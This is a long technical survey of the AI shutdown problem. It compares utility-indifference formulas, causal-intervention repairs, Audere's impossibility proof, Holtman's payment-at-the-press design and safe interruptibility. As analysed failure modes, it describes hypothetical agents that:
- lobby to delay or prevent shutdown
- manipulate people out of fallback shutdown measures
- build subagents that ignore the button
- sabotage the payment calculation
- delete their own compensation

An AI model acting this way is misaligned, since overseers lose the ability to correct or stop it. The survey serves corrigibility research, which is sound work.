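The 2015 paper, which Armstrong co-wrote, describes its formula as a variation on his utility indifference, though people often treat its counterexamples as refuting the original technique. The difference matters because the formula takes its averages from cases with and without a press, and the agent can influence which cases those are. Armstrong's *Utility indifference* uses a measurement that the agent can't influence, and makes a separate correction for each complete history up to that measurement.

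The coin and the arm are not a problem for the 2010 version, for the reason Armstrong gave in reply to the lottery challenge. The coin lands before the measurement decides whether a press takes effect, so the agent's compensation after tails is 0, and using the arm is worth 5, which is no more than watching is worth. According to the forum digest, Fallenstein also found that Armstrong's approach avoids the exact problem in the paper, though it still distorts the probabilities the agent acts on and can lead it to act foolishly.

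The subagent failure is less clear. Soares and colleagues say in a single sentence that Armstrong's version avoids it but still makes the agent act on incorrect beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles. They cite his 2015 paper on value selection, then forthcoming, for this claim.

The claim is hard to reconcile with the formulas. The 2010 correction also cancels any loss that follows when the measurement gives 1, so an agent that uses it has no reason to prepare for that result either. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that acts as a pure maximiser of one utility function before its goals change and of another afterwards. According to Soares and colleagues, their own agent neglects its shutdown behaviour because it acts exactly like a U_N maximiser before a press. An agent that fits Armstrong's description should neglect it for the same reason.

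In *All the indifference designs*, Armstrong described a different fault in his original idea, and credited two other researchers with clarifying it. The original scheme compares a press that works with a press that fails, but designers want to compare a press with a decision not to press. After a failed press, people might panic, try again or look for another way to shut the AI down, so its prospects would be quite different from those in a world where people were content to let it run. The 2015 formula makes the comparison designers want, but it loses the protection that a random measurement provided, because the decision not to press depends on how things are going and on what the agent has done to influence people.

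## The causal repair and the bad bets it leaves

Soares and colleagues left counterfactual reasoning for later work, but their readers took it up straight away. Nate Soares, the paper's first author, announced the paper on LessWrong under the username So8res in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (2014), and commenters developed a repair there.

A reader called Karl suggested changing the bonus so that, after a press, the agent would get the highest U_N it could still have achieved following the same observation. It would then choose its first action like a U_N maximiser that expects to keep maximising U_N even after a press. It would gain nothing from an arm that presses the button after tails, because carrying on after tails gets it 0.

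Karl's version still subtracts the value of U_S, so the agent would still write machinery software that ignores the button. A reader called lackofcheese proposed adding U_S instead, so that both functions count in every case. Without a press, the agent gets U_N plus the highest U_S it could have obtained after the same observation. With a press, it gets U_S plus the highest U_N it could have obtained. With the earlier numbers for the machinery, the agent writes software that halts on command, because that is worth 10 + 5 = 15, while software that ignores the button is worth 10.01 − 1,000 = −989.99.

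An earlier attempt by lackofcheese added the average of U_N over cases where the button isn't pressed to the average of U_S over cases where it is. Karl pointed out that this agent would manage the news, wanting the button pressed after news that was bad under U_N and not pressed after news that was bad under U_S.

So8res replied with a more compact version that uses causal interventions:

- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)].
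- If somebody does, U = U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed)].

The second term in each line is the value the agent would expect under the other utility function if something outside the normal course of events had set the button the other way. So8res thought this seemed to meet all the paper's requirements but expected further flaws, since the team had taken a while to notice that their first version managed the news.

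The two of them noted that an AI might decide it had to take over the world in order to save it, and build an army of subagents without shutdown features because the gain under U_N outweighed the loss under U_S. Multiplying U_S by a larger number would prevent this, but U_S would then dominate small decisions. The formula still lacks a rate of exchange between U_N and shutdown safety, which lackofcheese thought a well-designed U_S could supply by penalising large failures more heavily. So8res worried that the formula depends on one particular agent's expectations. A second agent that maximised the same formula might exploit the first one's mistakes, for instance by arranging a button press wherever the first agent had overestimated U_N.

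### The coin again

When the agent supposes that nobody pressed the button, it must also decide which other facts to hold fixed. The coin and arm examples show how much depends on that choice.

Suppose again that U_N gives 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and that U_S gives 0 for shutting down. If the agent only watches the toss, it expects to get 5. If it builds the arm, there are two possible outcomes. On heads, nothing presses the button and the agent gets 10. On tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets E[U_N | do(not pressed)].

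So8res explained later in the thread that the agent calculates this term from its model of the world before the observation, changing only the state of the button. In that model the coin has not landed, so the term is 5. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, whereas it was worth 10 under the original formula. The agent still builds the arm, and would give up almost 2.5 to do so.

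This agent keeps its actual result when the result is good and exchanges it for an average when the result is bad. That is a milder fault than an infinite improbability drive. If a lottery ticket pays either a prize or nothing, a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses raises the ticket's value to the agent, but to less than double. With the device, a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 is worth just under 0.002 to the agent, so it would not spend assets worth 10 on the ticket.

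Now suppose the agent holds the coin at its actual result. After tails, the term is 0, and building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If building the arm lowers utility even slightly, the agent won't build it. Compensating the agent at the moment of the press, after the coin has landed, would have the same effect.

In Pearl's theory, the first of these two calculations is an intervention, and the second is a counterfactual, which first takes account of what actually happened and then changes the button. The instruction to "use a counterfactual" therefore doesn't define a utility function by itself, because the designer still has to decide what to hold fixed.

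### A deal that pays only in the supposed case

In the same thread, Armstrong raised an objection he called "Benja's blackmail", after Benja Fallenstein. It describes a bad deal rather than a threat. Someone asks the agent to give up 1 unit of U_N and promises 2 units in return if nobody presses the button. But a press is certain, so an agent that accepts loses 1 unit.

To work out what the agent would do, So8res divided its observation into two parts. P records whether the button counts as pressed, and R covers everything else, including the sight of people pushing the button. The intervention changes only P.

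If the promised payment depends on what people physically do, the agent refuses the deal. It can suppose that P reads "not pressed" while people push the button anyway, so it expects no payment and values the deal at −1. But if the payment depends on P, supposing that P reads "not pressed" means supposing that the payment arrives. The agent then values the deal at −1 + 2 = 1 and accepts. It would also give up 1,000 for a promise of 2,000.

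So8res conceded the point. The obvious fix is to make the agent act as though nothing else in the world could depend on P, so that it wouldn't believe a blackmailer's promise. So8res thought this would be very hard to set up and called it "horribly hacky". Armstrong considered a rule against deals that exist only because of how the agent's algorithm works, but found it too rigid and wondered whether a probabilistic version might do better.

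### An asteroid and a three-sided die

Other researchers reached the do() operator from a different starting point. The wiki page *utility indifference* begins with an agent that scores each action as 0.75 times the average of U_N among cases without a press, plus 0.25 times the average of U_S among cases with one. These weights stay fixed whatever the real chance of a press.

Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which is terrible under U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. The asteroid now misses in every case where the agent doesn't press the button, so the agent acts as though it had cut the chance of a strike to 25%.

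Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for a rule that uses the real chance of a press, so that the agent chooses an action that is best given the chance of a press that the action itself produces. With conditional averages, such an action may not exist. If the agent starts from a 10% chance of a press, pressing exactly when the asteroid hits seems to cut the risk of a hit to 10%. That plan makes a press 99% likely, and at 99%, pressing exactly when the asteroid misses looks better because it seems to cut the risk to 1%. This second plan makes a press only 1% likely, so the first looks better again, and the agent never settles.

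Olah and Taylor therefore put an intervention in each half of the calculation. Setting the button from outside breaks any link between it and the asteroid, so the chance of a strike stays at 99% under both plans. Their rule also deals with the coin and the arm, because under do(not pressed) the average of U_N is 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm. Their rule uses only supposed results, whereas So8res's formula combines actual results with supposed ones, which lets the agent exchange one for the other.

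A physical device can imitate this rule, which makes its effects easier to see. Before anyone can reach the button, a hidden mechanism rolls a three-sided die with very uneven odds:

- One time in a million, the mechanism jams the button so that it stays up. The agent's score is then U_N.
- One time in a million, the mechanism pushes the button down by itself. The score is then U_S.
- The rest of the time, the button works normally, and the agent scores 0 whatever it does.

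The agent sees whether the button goes down but never sees the die. A designer can weight the first two cases differently. Putting nearly all the weight on U_N gives a variant of utility indifference, and weighting the cases by the real chance of a press gives Olah and Taylor's rule.

This agent has no reason to push the button or protect it, because forcing the button either way makes no difference in the only two cases where the agent can score. It also obeys the button, because it can score only under U_S if the button goes down and only under U_N if it stays up. Until the agent knows which will happen, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions.

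The weakness is that the agent's behavior depends only on what happens in two cases in a million. The die example confirms a suspicion recorded on the wiki page that an agent following Olah and Taylor's rule might misbehave because it gives the actual world almost no probability.

### Bets against people's intentions

In the earlier example, the project is equally likely to go well or badly, and the programmers press the button exactly when it goes badly. In normal operation, then, a failed project never occurs with an unpressed button. When the die jams the button, however, the button stays unpressed however the project goes, so half of those cases combine a failed project with an unpressed button.

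Someone now offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the project fails and the button stays up. The agent values the ticket at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and buys it, provided the price does not affect U_S. The ticket pays out about once in two million times, so the seller almost always keeps the 1. Anyone with ordinary beliefs about why people press shutdown buttons can take the agent's money this way, because the agent bets as though the button's state were unrelated to what people want.

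The same blind spot makes the agent disregard warnings. Suppose it sees a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if a press follows, a staple is worth 2 if no press follows, and anything else is worth 0. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 2.5. But the agent only cares about cases where something other than the coin sets the button, so it ignores the coin when choosing what to make. It always makes paperclips, because 3 is more than 2, and averages 1.5.

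With a real shutdown button, the sight of people reaching for it might play the role of the coin. Designers would want the agent to start winding down its work and limit any damage when it sees this, but an agent that relies on do() carries on as if it had seen nothing.

### Preparing for people whose button has failed

A second problem is more dangerous than losing bets. When the die jams the button, people may push it, find that it doesn't work, and try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about these cases, so it has a reason to prepare for them.

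Suppose there is an even chance that people will push the button. If they push it and it fails, they will destroy the AI, which lowers U_N from 10 to 0. In the cases where the button jams, the AI expects 5 if it leaves people alone. If it can give up 1 to manipulate them into never using other means of stopping it, it expects 9, so it manipulates them. The button will almost certainly work, but people no longer have a fallback if it fails.

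People could promise to do nothing if the button fails. That would help only if the agent believed them, and it would leave them relying on a single mechanism.

This problem comes from supposing do(not pressed), not from the die. The supposition removes the press but leaves its causes in place, so people the AI has alarmed remain alarmed. Armstrong's 2010 scheme has the same problem with failed detonations, and the 2015 formula avoids it only by letting the agent influence which cases go into the average.

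Stratified indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2017 as a repair for his lottery example, is meant to avoid both problems. It scores each case by the goal people would have chosen if the AI had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The AI then no longer gains by forcing people to choose u after a win and v after a loss. If the ticket wins and people would have chosen v, the AI is still scored on v but has spent the winnings on u. The manipulation is worth 0.3, compared with 0.325 for leaving people alone.

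But an agent with stratified indifference cares about what people would have chosen, and has no particular desire to keep the mechanism by which they actually choose. Armstrong acknowledged this, and added that the agent might not preserve its own design if it could rewrite itself. One of his readers worked out a further consequence. Suppose patient people would not shut down an AI that did nothing, and the AI knows that its makers are patient. If its later actions alarm them and they order it to shut down, it will ignore them. Stratified indifference therefore fails the first requirement, which even the fixed reward met.

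### Northland and Southland

By 2023, researchers had tried conditional averages, fixed weights and interventions, and each had led to some kind of foolish bet. Audere (2023) showed why in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*. The proof concerns two conditions on an agent that should pursue a utility function U while staying indifferent to some event, such as a button press.

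- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions leave the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value of U.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has a higher average of U than another among the cases where the event happens, and also among the cases where it doesn't, the agent prefers that action, however the two affect the event's probability.

The first condition is one way to state precisely the requirement that the agent otherwise maximises U_N. The second follows from the requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press. An agent that violates the second condition is willing to accept less both with and without a press to change how likely a press is.

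Audere's example is a war that either Northland or Southland will win. The agent should profit from betting on the war but be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier charges 0.1 for carrying a bet against the country he visits. He also argues for peace and will probably persuade that country's king to surrender, so it has only a 10% chance of winning.

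| Action | Value if Northland wins | Value if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN: go to Northland, bet on Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| NS: go to Northland, bet on Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| SS: go to Southland, bet on Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| SN: go to Southland, bet on Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

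The two conditions settle four comparisons:

1. The agent prefers NS to NN. The chance that Northland wins is the same, and 0.8 is more than 0.1, so this is a pure bet.
2. It prefers SS to NS by weak indifference, because 0 is better than −0.1 if Northland wins, and 1 is better than 0.9 if Southland wins.
3. It prefers SN to SS, which is again a pure bet with 0.8 against 0.1.
4. It prefers NN to SN by weak indifference, because 1 is better than 0.9 if Northland wins, and 0 is better than −0.1 if Southland wins.

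So the agent prefers NN to SN, SN to SS, SS to NS, and NS to NN. These preferences are circular, so no utility function can produce them, because NN would need a higher utility than itself. An agent with them might pay a small fee for each switch and end up with the action it started from.

The conflict arises because SS is better than NS whoever wins but much worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. NS does well because the courier makes the side the agent has bet on likely to win. An ordinary maximiser of U would pay the courier's 0.1 for that, but an agent indifferent to the war should not pay anything to influence it.

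One commenter translated the example into a shutdown problem. Visiting Northland corresponds to behaving in a way that looks dangerous and will probably lead to a shutdown. Betting on Northland corresponds to building factories and laboratories that are useful only if the AI keeps running. Betting on Southland corresponds to doing cautious work that people can interrupt without losing anything.

Another commenter noticed that the agent could toss a coin to choose between NS and SN. This is worth 0.8 on average whichever country wins, and leaves each side with an even chance. None of the four original actions is better in both cases, so the agent could choose the coin toss without violating weak indifference. But the two conditions still rank the original four in a circle, and the agent may not always be able to toss a coin.

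Audere shows how to build a similar example for any utility function that gives at least two outcomes different values. Every consistent agent must therefore break one of the conditions in some situation, though it may satisfy both in many others.

Designers also can't avoid the result by asking for a more modest kind of indifference, where the agent is indifferent between any two actions that have the same averages in both cases. Suppose action A has higher averages than action B in both cases, and action C has A's averages and B's probability of a press. The agent prefers C to B as a pure bet and is indifferent between C and A, so it must prefer A to B. The modest condition, combined with sane preferences over pure bets, therefore implies weak indifference and leads back to the same circle.

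### A paperclip against a million

The 2015 formula satisfies the modest condition, so it has to fail on pure bets. Audere gives the example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist a year from now. Someone offers it a bet on whether anyone will press its shutdown button. The bet stays in a sealed container for 364 days, so it cannot affect whether anyone presses the button. The agent gains 1 paperclip if nobody presses it and loses a million if somebody does.

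The agent takes the bet even when a press is 99% likely and the expected loss is almost 990,000 paperclips, because the compensation term offsets the loss. It also takes the bet under Olah and Taylor's rule if U_S does not depend on the number of paperclips, because it gains 1 under do(not pressed).

Under the version that Karl and lackofcheese proposed in 2014, the agent refuses the bet. This version holds the whole observation fixed, including the press, so after a press the agent counts the million lost paperclips. But it fails on weak indifference, because the agent will spend resources to prevent a press if someone else has already arranged for a press to destroy a million paperclips.

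Some commenters doubted that an agent with a shutdown button should make sane pure bets. One imagined an AI that uses nanomedicine to raise human intelligence, and gets more from U_N the sooner it succeeds. It could run careful studies with people's cooperation, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence but also rewrites people's values so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance of a press is close to zero either way. The virus works sooner, so an agent that makes sane pure bets must release it. The condition accounts for how likely a press is, but not for whether people refrain from pressing because they are satisfied or because the AI has altered them.

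This is a serious objection to the condition, but the commenter's remedy is less convincing. The remedy adds a weighted average of U_N under do(not pressed) to a weighted average of U_S under do(pressed), the same calculation the die imitates. The agent would therefore make bad bets and prepare for people whose button had failed. It might also release the virus, because the virus still works sooner under do(not pressed). Only a U_S that penalised the virus heavily enough would prevent this.

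Another commenter suggested that an AI should care only about cases in which it stays on, so that it would not plan for good outcomes after its shutdown button had been pressed. Audere replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars to win one cent that nobody would press the button. Audere did not claim that the proof rules out a solution to the shutdown problem, or that the two conditions capture everything designers want. Audere proposed to stop guessing at formulas and look for agents that break one of the conditions in a limited way, so that the resulting behaviour is safe or the loss has a known bound.

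## Paying the agent at the moment of the press

The 2015 formula sets the agent's compensation when it takes its first action, before the outcome is known. If the agent is compensated only after somebody presses the button, the calculation can start from the agent's actual situation.

In September 2025 a LessWrong commenter illustrated this with two people in London. Bob is walking to Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice is elsewhere in the city with a transmitter. If anyone presses its button, Bob's destination changes to St Paul's Cathedral, and a device works out how long each walk would take from where he is. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, with an hour left before midnight, he was expecting £40 and can now earn only £30, so the device adds £10.

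In general, the agent's score after a press is

U_S + V_N − V_S

V_N is the utility the agent would expect from that moment on if it kept U_N, and V_S is the utility it expects under U_S. The average value of U_S is V_S, so those two terms cancel on average and leave V_N.

Suppose a closed road doubles Bob's walk to the bridge to 40 minutes, so he expects £20. If Alice presses the button at that point, the cathedral would bring him £30, so the device deducts £10. A press therefore can't make up for his bad luck. It also can't make up for tails in the example of the coin and the arm, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm.

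### Three versions of the payment

Armstrong gave an early version in his 2015 paper on value selection. A signal to change the agent's goal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but rarely blocks it permanently. When the signal gets through, the agent's new utility subtracts the value it expects from the new goal and adds the value it would have expected from the old goal if the device had blocked the signal. The coin has already landed by then, so if it came up tails, both expectations assume tails.

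Armstrong proved that this agent maximises only its first goal until the change and only its second goal afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. It also ignores the coming change when it plans. Suppose the agent can score 10 on its current goal by doing a task today, or 11 by doing it tomorrow, and knows that its goal will change tonight. It waits until tomorrow, and then never does the task because its goal has changed.

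Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, sort such schemes by three aims:

- **Event-dependent rewards:** the agent's reward depends on an event, but the agent has no reason to influence that event.
- **Effective disbelief:** the agent acts as if an event could never happen.
- **Seamless transition:** the agent pursues one reward and later another, as if it had not expected the change.

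Compensating the agent at the moment of change serves the last of these. In one example, a robot hands out wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the visitors are adults, and judging by looks whether a visitor is an adult is right two times in three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward if it asks for identification, or if a human spot check, which covers 1% of visitors, finds a mistake. At the bar, it gains 1 unit for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband.

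If the robot maximises the total, it gives wristbands to everybody, children included, because that is worth 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for giving them only to visitors who look like adults. A payment between the two jobs cancels whatever the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the spot checks affect what it does at the door. The checks reduce its reward by 1/200 per visitor if it gives everybody a wristband, and by 1/300 if it gives them only to visitors who look like adults. It therefore chooses the second option, and still sells drinks to people with wristbands afterwards.

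The theorem behind this example covers a change at a time fixed in advance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) deals with a button that people can press at any step. Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory and can predict its small world perfectly. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People are due to press the button at the end of the sixth step to stop petrol production, after which every new petrol car is worth −2. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

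Without compensation, the agent lobbies to delay the button press, and prevents it altogether if it has enough influence. If the agent is compensated when the button is pressed, it builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that, however much influence it has.

The timing of the correction has to be exact. Holtman also tried calculating it from the situation one step before the press, which counts the agent's last action under both goals. If that action produced nine petrol cars, they are worth 18 under the old goal and −18 under the new one, so subtracting the second value from the first gives the agent an undeserved bonus of 36. The simulated agent values early rewards more than late ones, so when its influence is strong enough, it lobbies for an early press to collect the bonus sooner.

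### What the calculation has to know

The payment removes the incentive only if its calculation includes everything the agent knows. If the calculation left out how the coin landed, the agent would gain by building the arm, as it did under So8res's formula.

Bob could exploit a similar gap. If he knows about the closed road but the device has no record of it, the device still calculates as if he were 20 minutes from the bridge. A press would then bring him £40 when he expected only £20, so he has a reason to take Alice's transmitter and press the button himself. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that when the agent's model of the world differs from the truth, the calculation must use the agent's model. That is easy in a theorem, where the agent's beliefs are written down, but much harder in a working system, where someone has to extract them.

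Holtman found a stranger way to exploit the calculation, which he calls virtual self-sabotage. His formula sets V_S to the reward that a hypothetical agent with only U_S would expect to get. The real agent has a larger reward function that contains U_S as one part. After a press the two agents behave identically, so V_S should match what the real agent will get. But the real agent can build a machine that inspects the agent's reward function and slows down electric car production only if it finds U_S alone. The machine never slows the real factory, but it would slow the hypothetical agent's factory, which lowers V_S and raises the payment.

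In London, Bob might arrange for guards to delay anyone whose original destination was the cathedral. The device simulates such a walker, estimates that the cathedral is 50 minutes away, and pays Bob £30. Bob then walks there in 30 minutes and collects £60 in total, instead of £40. In Holtman's simulations, the agent builds the machine and then lobbies for an early press.

He found the problem because he couldn't complete his proof without assuming that the world responds to the real and imagined agents in the same way, and he then asked what an agent could do if that assumption were false. One repair is to shield the agent's internals so that no detector can read them. A better one is to change the calculation so that the imagined agent has the same reward function as the real one, and a detector can't tell them apart. The proof then no longer needs the assumption.

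### No preparation for the other goal

The commenter pointed out that Bob won't spend even a second preparing for a change of destination. Suppose he can take a direct route to the bridge or one that is a minute longer but passes close to the cathedral, and Alice presses the button ten minutes into his walk.

| Route | Time left to the bridge | Time left to the cathedral | Earned at the cathedral | Payment | Total |
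| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | £20 | £20 | £40 |
| Past the cathedral | 11 minutes | 5 minutes | £45 | −£6 | £39 |

Bob takes the direct route and reaches the cathedral 25 minutes later than he could have. He would do this even if he were certain that Alice was about to press the button.

This is the subagent failure in a different setting, and changing when the agent is rewarded does not fix it. Armstrong acknowledged that his agent would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. He called this a feature of the design, since indifference requires it, but accepted that it might be undesirable. The agent also does not value the shutdown mechanism itself and may dismantle it if it needs the materials.

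In the earlier example with paperclips and staples, an agent that is paid at the press always makes staples, even when it has seen the coin land heads and knows that a press will follow, because the payment equals what the staples would have been worth without a press. Its average under the original scoring is 1, which is lower than that of the agent that relied on do().

Holtman's factory agent behaves in the same way:

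- It can halt production for one step to install equipment that makes 20 electric cars at a time. This would double its output after the press, but 20 electric cars are worth no more than ten petrol cars before it, so the agent doesn't install the equipment.
- In the step just before the press, it halts production to install equipment for making more petrol cars, which it never uses.
- If something will later destroy its ability to make electric cars, it won't give up a single petrol car to prevent this. After the press it ends up producing nothing.

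Holtman's remedy adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal goal. It applies whenever the best result the agent could still achieve under U_S falls below a minimum, set at 5 in the simulations. The penalty also counts in the imagined futures used to calculate the payment, so the agent has no reason to hurry or delay the press. With the penalty, the agent gives up the one car and keeps its ability to make electric ones.

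The penalty also affects which subagents the agent builds. The factory agent can build a second petrol line that stops on command or one that never stops, at the same cost. The penalty makes it build the line that stops. Otherwise it would be indifferent between them, and would presumably build the line that never stops if that were even slightly cheaper.

This sets an exchange rate between ordinary work and safe shutdown, which the 2015 requirements left out. But the rate applies only at the minimum, so an agent that could still achieve 100 under U_S would let that fall to 5 for one extra petrol car. The penalty also covers only what U_S measures. In Holtman's example, U_S counts finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make sure that a subagent building only petrol engines can be stopped.

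For such cases Holtman relies mainly on the expectation that advanced agents will have reason to keep control of their subagents anyway, because their own plans may change. This is somewhat plausible, since if the main agent can redirect a subagent, it can also stop it after a press. But the agent has to gain more from this flexibility than it loses under U_N, and the compensation doesn't guarantee that. Holtman suggests additional penalties and rules for the market in components, then assumes for the rest of the paper that the expectation holds.

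### Bets and side effects

Bob's attitude to bets depends on what the payment covers. Someone offers him a bet in which he wins £1 if nobody presses the button before midnight and loses £1,000 if somebody does. A press is 99% likely.

If the device pays only for the difference in walking time, Bob refuses the bet, because he would have to bear the loss. But if he is already bound by such a bet, he has a strong reason to steal Alice's transmitter. If the device instead restores everything he would have had without a press, including the £1, he has no reason to interfere, but he accepts the bet however likely a press is. Audere's proof shows that no version can always avoid both faults.

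Armstrong and O'Rourke show that the second kind of behaviour comes with effective disbelief. An agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knows the coin is fair but receives a fixed reward whenever it lands heads will do the same, because losing the bet doesn't reduce that reward. They prove that the two agents act identically, provided the agent can't influence the event it disregards.

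Holtman's payment is based on what the agent would get if the button were pressed but it kept its old goal, so it doesn't cancel any gain or loss that the press itself brings under U_N. He tested this by letting the factory agent press or disable the button, with either action slightly changing production in that step. The agent left the button alone when interfering lowered production by 1%, but when interfering raised production by 1%, it either pressed or disabled the button and was indifferent between the two.

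Some losing gambles disappear, though. Holtman simulated a version of the coin and arm example in which the agent bets one step's production. It makes 20 cars instead of 10 if it wins, but if it loses, it makes none and an arm presses the button.

| Chance of winning | No compensation | 2015 formula | Payment at the press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Refuses | Gambles | Refuses |
| 50% | Refuses | Gambles | Indifferent |
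| 60% | Refuses | Gambles | Gambles |
| 70% | Gambles | Gambles | Gambles |

An agent paid at the moment of the press decides whether to gamble based on the odds alone, without considering the arm. It still breaks requirement 3 when the odds are good, because the gamble comes with an arm that uses no resources. Holtman's fix is to ensure that the agent could take the same gamble without an arm, and that building one uses up resources.

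He recommends the same approach for the button in general. For example, the agent could keep its normal goal only as long as it receives signed permission messages from an operations centre, and people would "press" the button by ceasing to send them. To disable this button, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key. With payment at the press, even a slight loss from interfering is enough to deter the agent, as long as interfering brings no benefit that outweighs it. Such benefits are hard to rule out when it is people who press the button, because much of what an agent does to people in the course of its work could also affect whether they press it.

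### Whether the agent keeps the payment

An agent that can rewrite itself might delete the compensation. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their agent could do so without losing any expected reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, so that the agent keeps a small stake in that goal.

Holtman finds somewhat more resistance to removing the payment. His agent judges a successor by its own current reward function, and a successor without the payment would waste production on lobbying. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the payment. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies to delay the press. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function raises the necessary bribe to just over 5,000 cars. But an agent with such a large penalty might also devote a lot of resources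 to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats.

Leaving the agent a stake in the new goal also has a drawback. When Holtman set the compensation to only 90% of its full value, the agent built the petrol line that stops on command even without the penalty for losing its options under U_S, but it also began lobbying to delay the press.

### Is the narrow problem solved?

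The London example was a reply to a dialogue about failed attempts at the shutdown problem. According to the dialogue, one idea gives an AI a reason to terrify its user after every setback, so that setbacks coincide with presses. The commenter replied that compensating the AI at the moment of the press fully solves the narrow problem of switching between two goals without giving the AI a reason to control the switch. The commenter also wondered why people who knew the earlier work still presented the problem as unsolved.

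The commenter is right on the specific charge. If the button is pressed after a setback, the agent receives only the value that remained after the setback, so it gains nothing by terrifying the user. The answer also works for the narrow problem as stated, if the calculation is accurate and the press has no side effects that the agent cares about. But Bob's refusal to prepare still violates requirement 4, which concerns subagents.

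Holtman makes the larger claim that his design meets all five of the 2015 requirements and closes the major open points. He argues that the 2015 paper reached its pessimistic conclusion partly because its model put the agent's utility function outside the world, so nothing could damage it and the agent had no reason to protect it. That may explain why the 2015 agent did not guard its own goals, but it doesn't explain the machinery that ignores the button, a failure caused by the compensation. Holtman proves that his agent acts on the right goal before and after a press, but for the requirements about the button and subagents he relies on physical precautions and on the expectation that agents will want stoppable subagents. He also notes that the agent in a later paper of his meets every requirement and still does some "lobbying for other reasons".

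*Human Control* approaches the question from the other direction, by listing conditions under which the 2015 formula would be safe:

1. When the agent pursues U_N as if no shutdown order could come, people still order a shutdown whenever letting it continue would be worse.
2. The agent's earlier actions leave it able to shut down, together with its subagents.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that people will order a shutdown and some chance that they won't.
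4. Shutting down never leaves people worse off than a neutral level.

Even then, the agent is guaranteed to obey a shutdown order only in circumstances where people would normally give one, and it might not obey an order given in other circumstances.

Paying the agent at the press could remove the need for condition 3, which the 2015 formula requires so that its averages are defined. Holtman's factory agent could foresee the press with certainty, so the 2015 formula had no cases without a press to average over. But conditions 1 and 2 assume away much of the original problem. Changing when the agent is paid doesn't make them more likely to hold, because the agent still pursues U_N alone until the press.

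*Human Control* gives a counterexample in which condition 1 fails. A person is equally likely to want an AI shut down or left running. The AI can earn slightly more under its normal goal by manipulating the person, who may then fail to order a shutdown they want. The indifferent AI manipulates the person and then obeys whatever order it receives. The person gets −1/4 on average, compared with 0 from an immediate shutdown. The rule based on do() leads to the same choice. So would payment at the press, because V_N includes the extra reward for manipulation whether or not the person orders a shutdown.

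## Safe interruptibility and the off-switch game

Giving the agent a compensating reward when someone presses the button requires calculating how much utility it expects under each of its goals. Two results from 2016 seemed to offer easier approaches. One showed that some ordinary learning algorithms don't learn to avoid interruption, even without compensation. The other showed that a robot unsure of what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. Both proofs are correct, but their assumptions exclude much of the shutdown problem.

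### Learning as if nobody interrupted

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for working outside to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns have changed its task.

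Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a different policy, such as standing still, and its records look as if it had chosen those actions itself. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it chooses in the long run the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

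Of two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, interruptions bias only Sarsa. Suppose the robot looks only one reward ahead, and standing still outside earns 0. Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there, which is carrying a box, even if an interruption prevented it. That value is 1, so the robot goes outside instead of sorting boxes. Sarsa uses the action that followed, which was standing still half the time, so the value is 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong remove this bias by slightly changing Sarsa to use an action drawn from its own policy in place of the forced one.

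"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible if the environment is finite, the agent can get from any situation to any other, and it keeps trying every action. An agent that people always stop at the door would never learn what is outside, so interruptions must sometimes fail. The chance of failure can shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

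### Planning around interruptions

Another theorem in the same paper shows that these agents would sometimes gain by avoiding interruption, even though their learning is unbiased.

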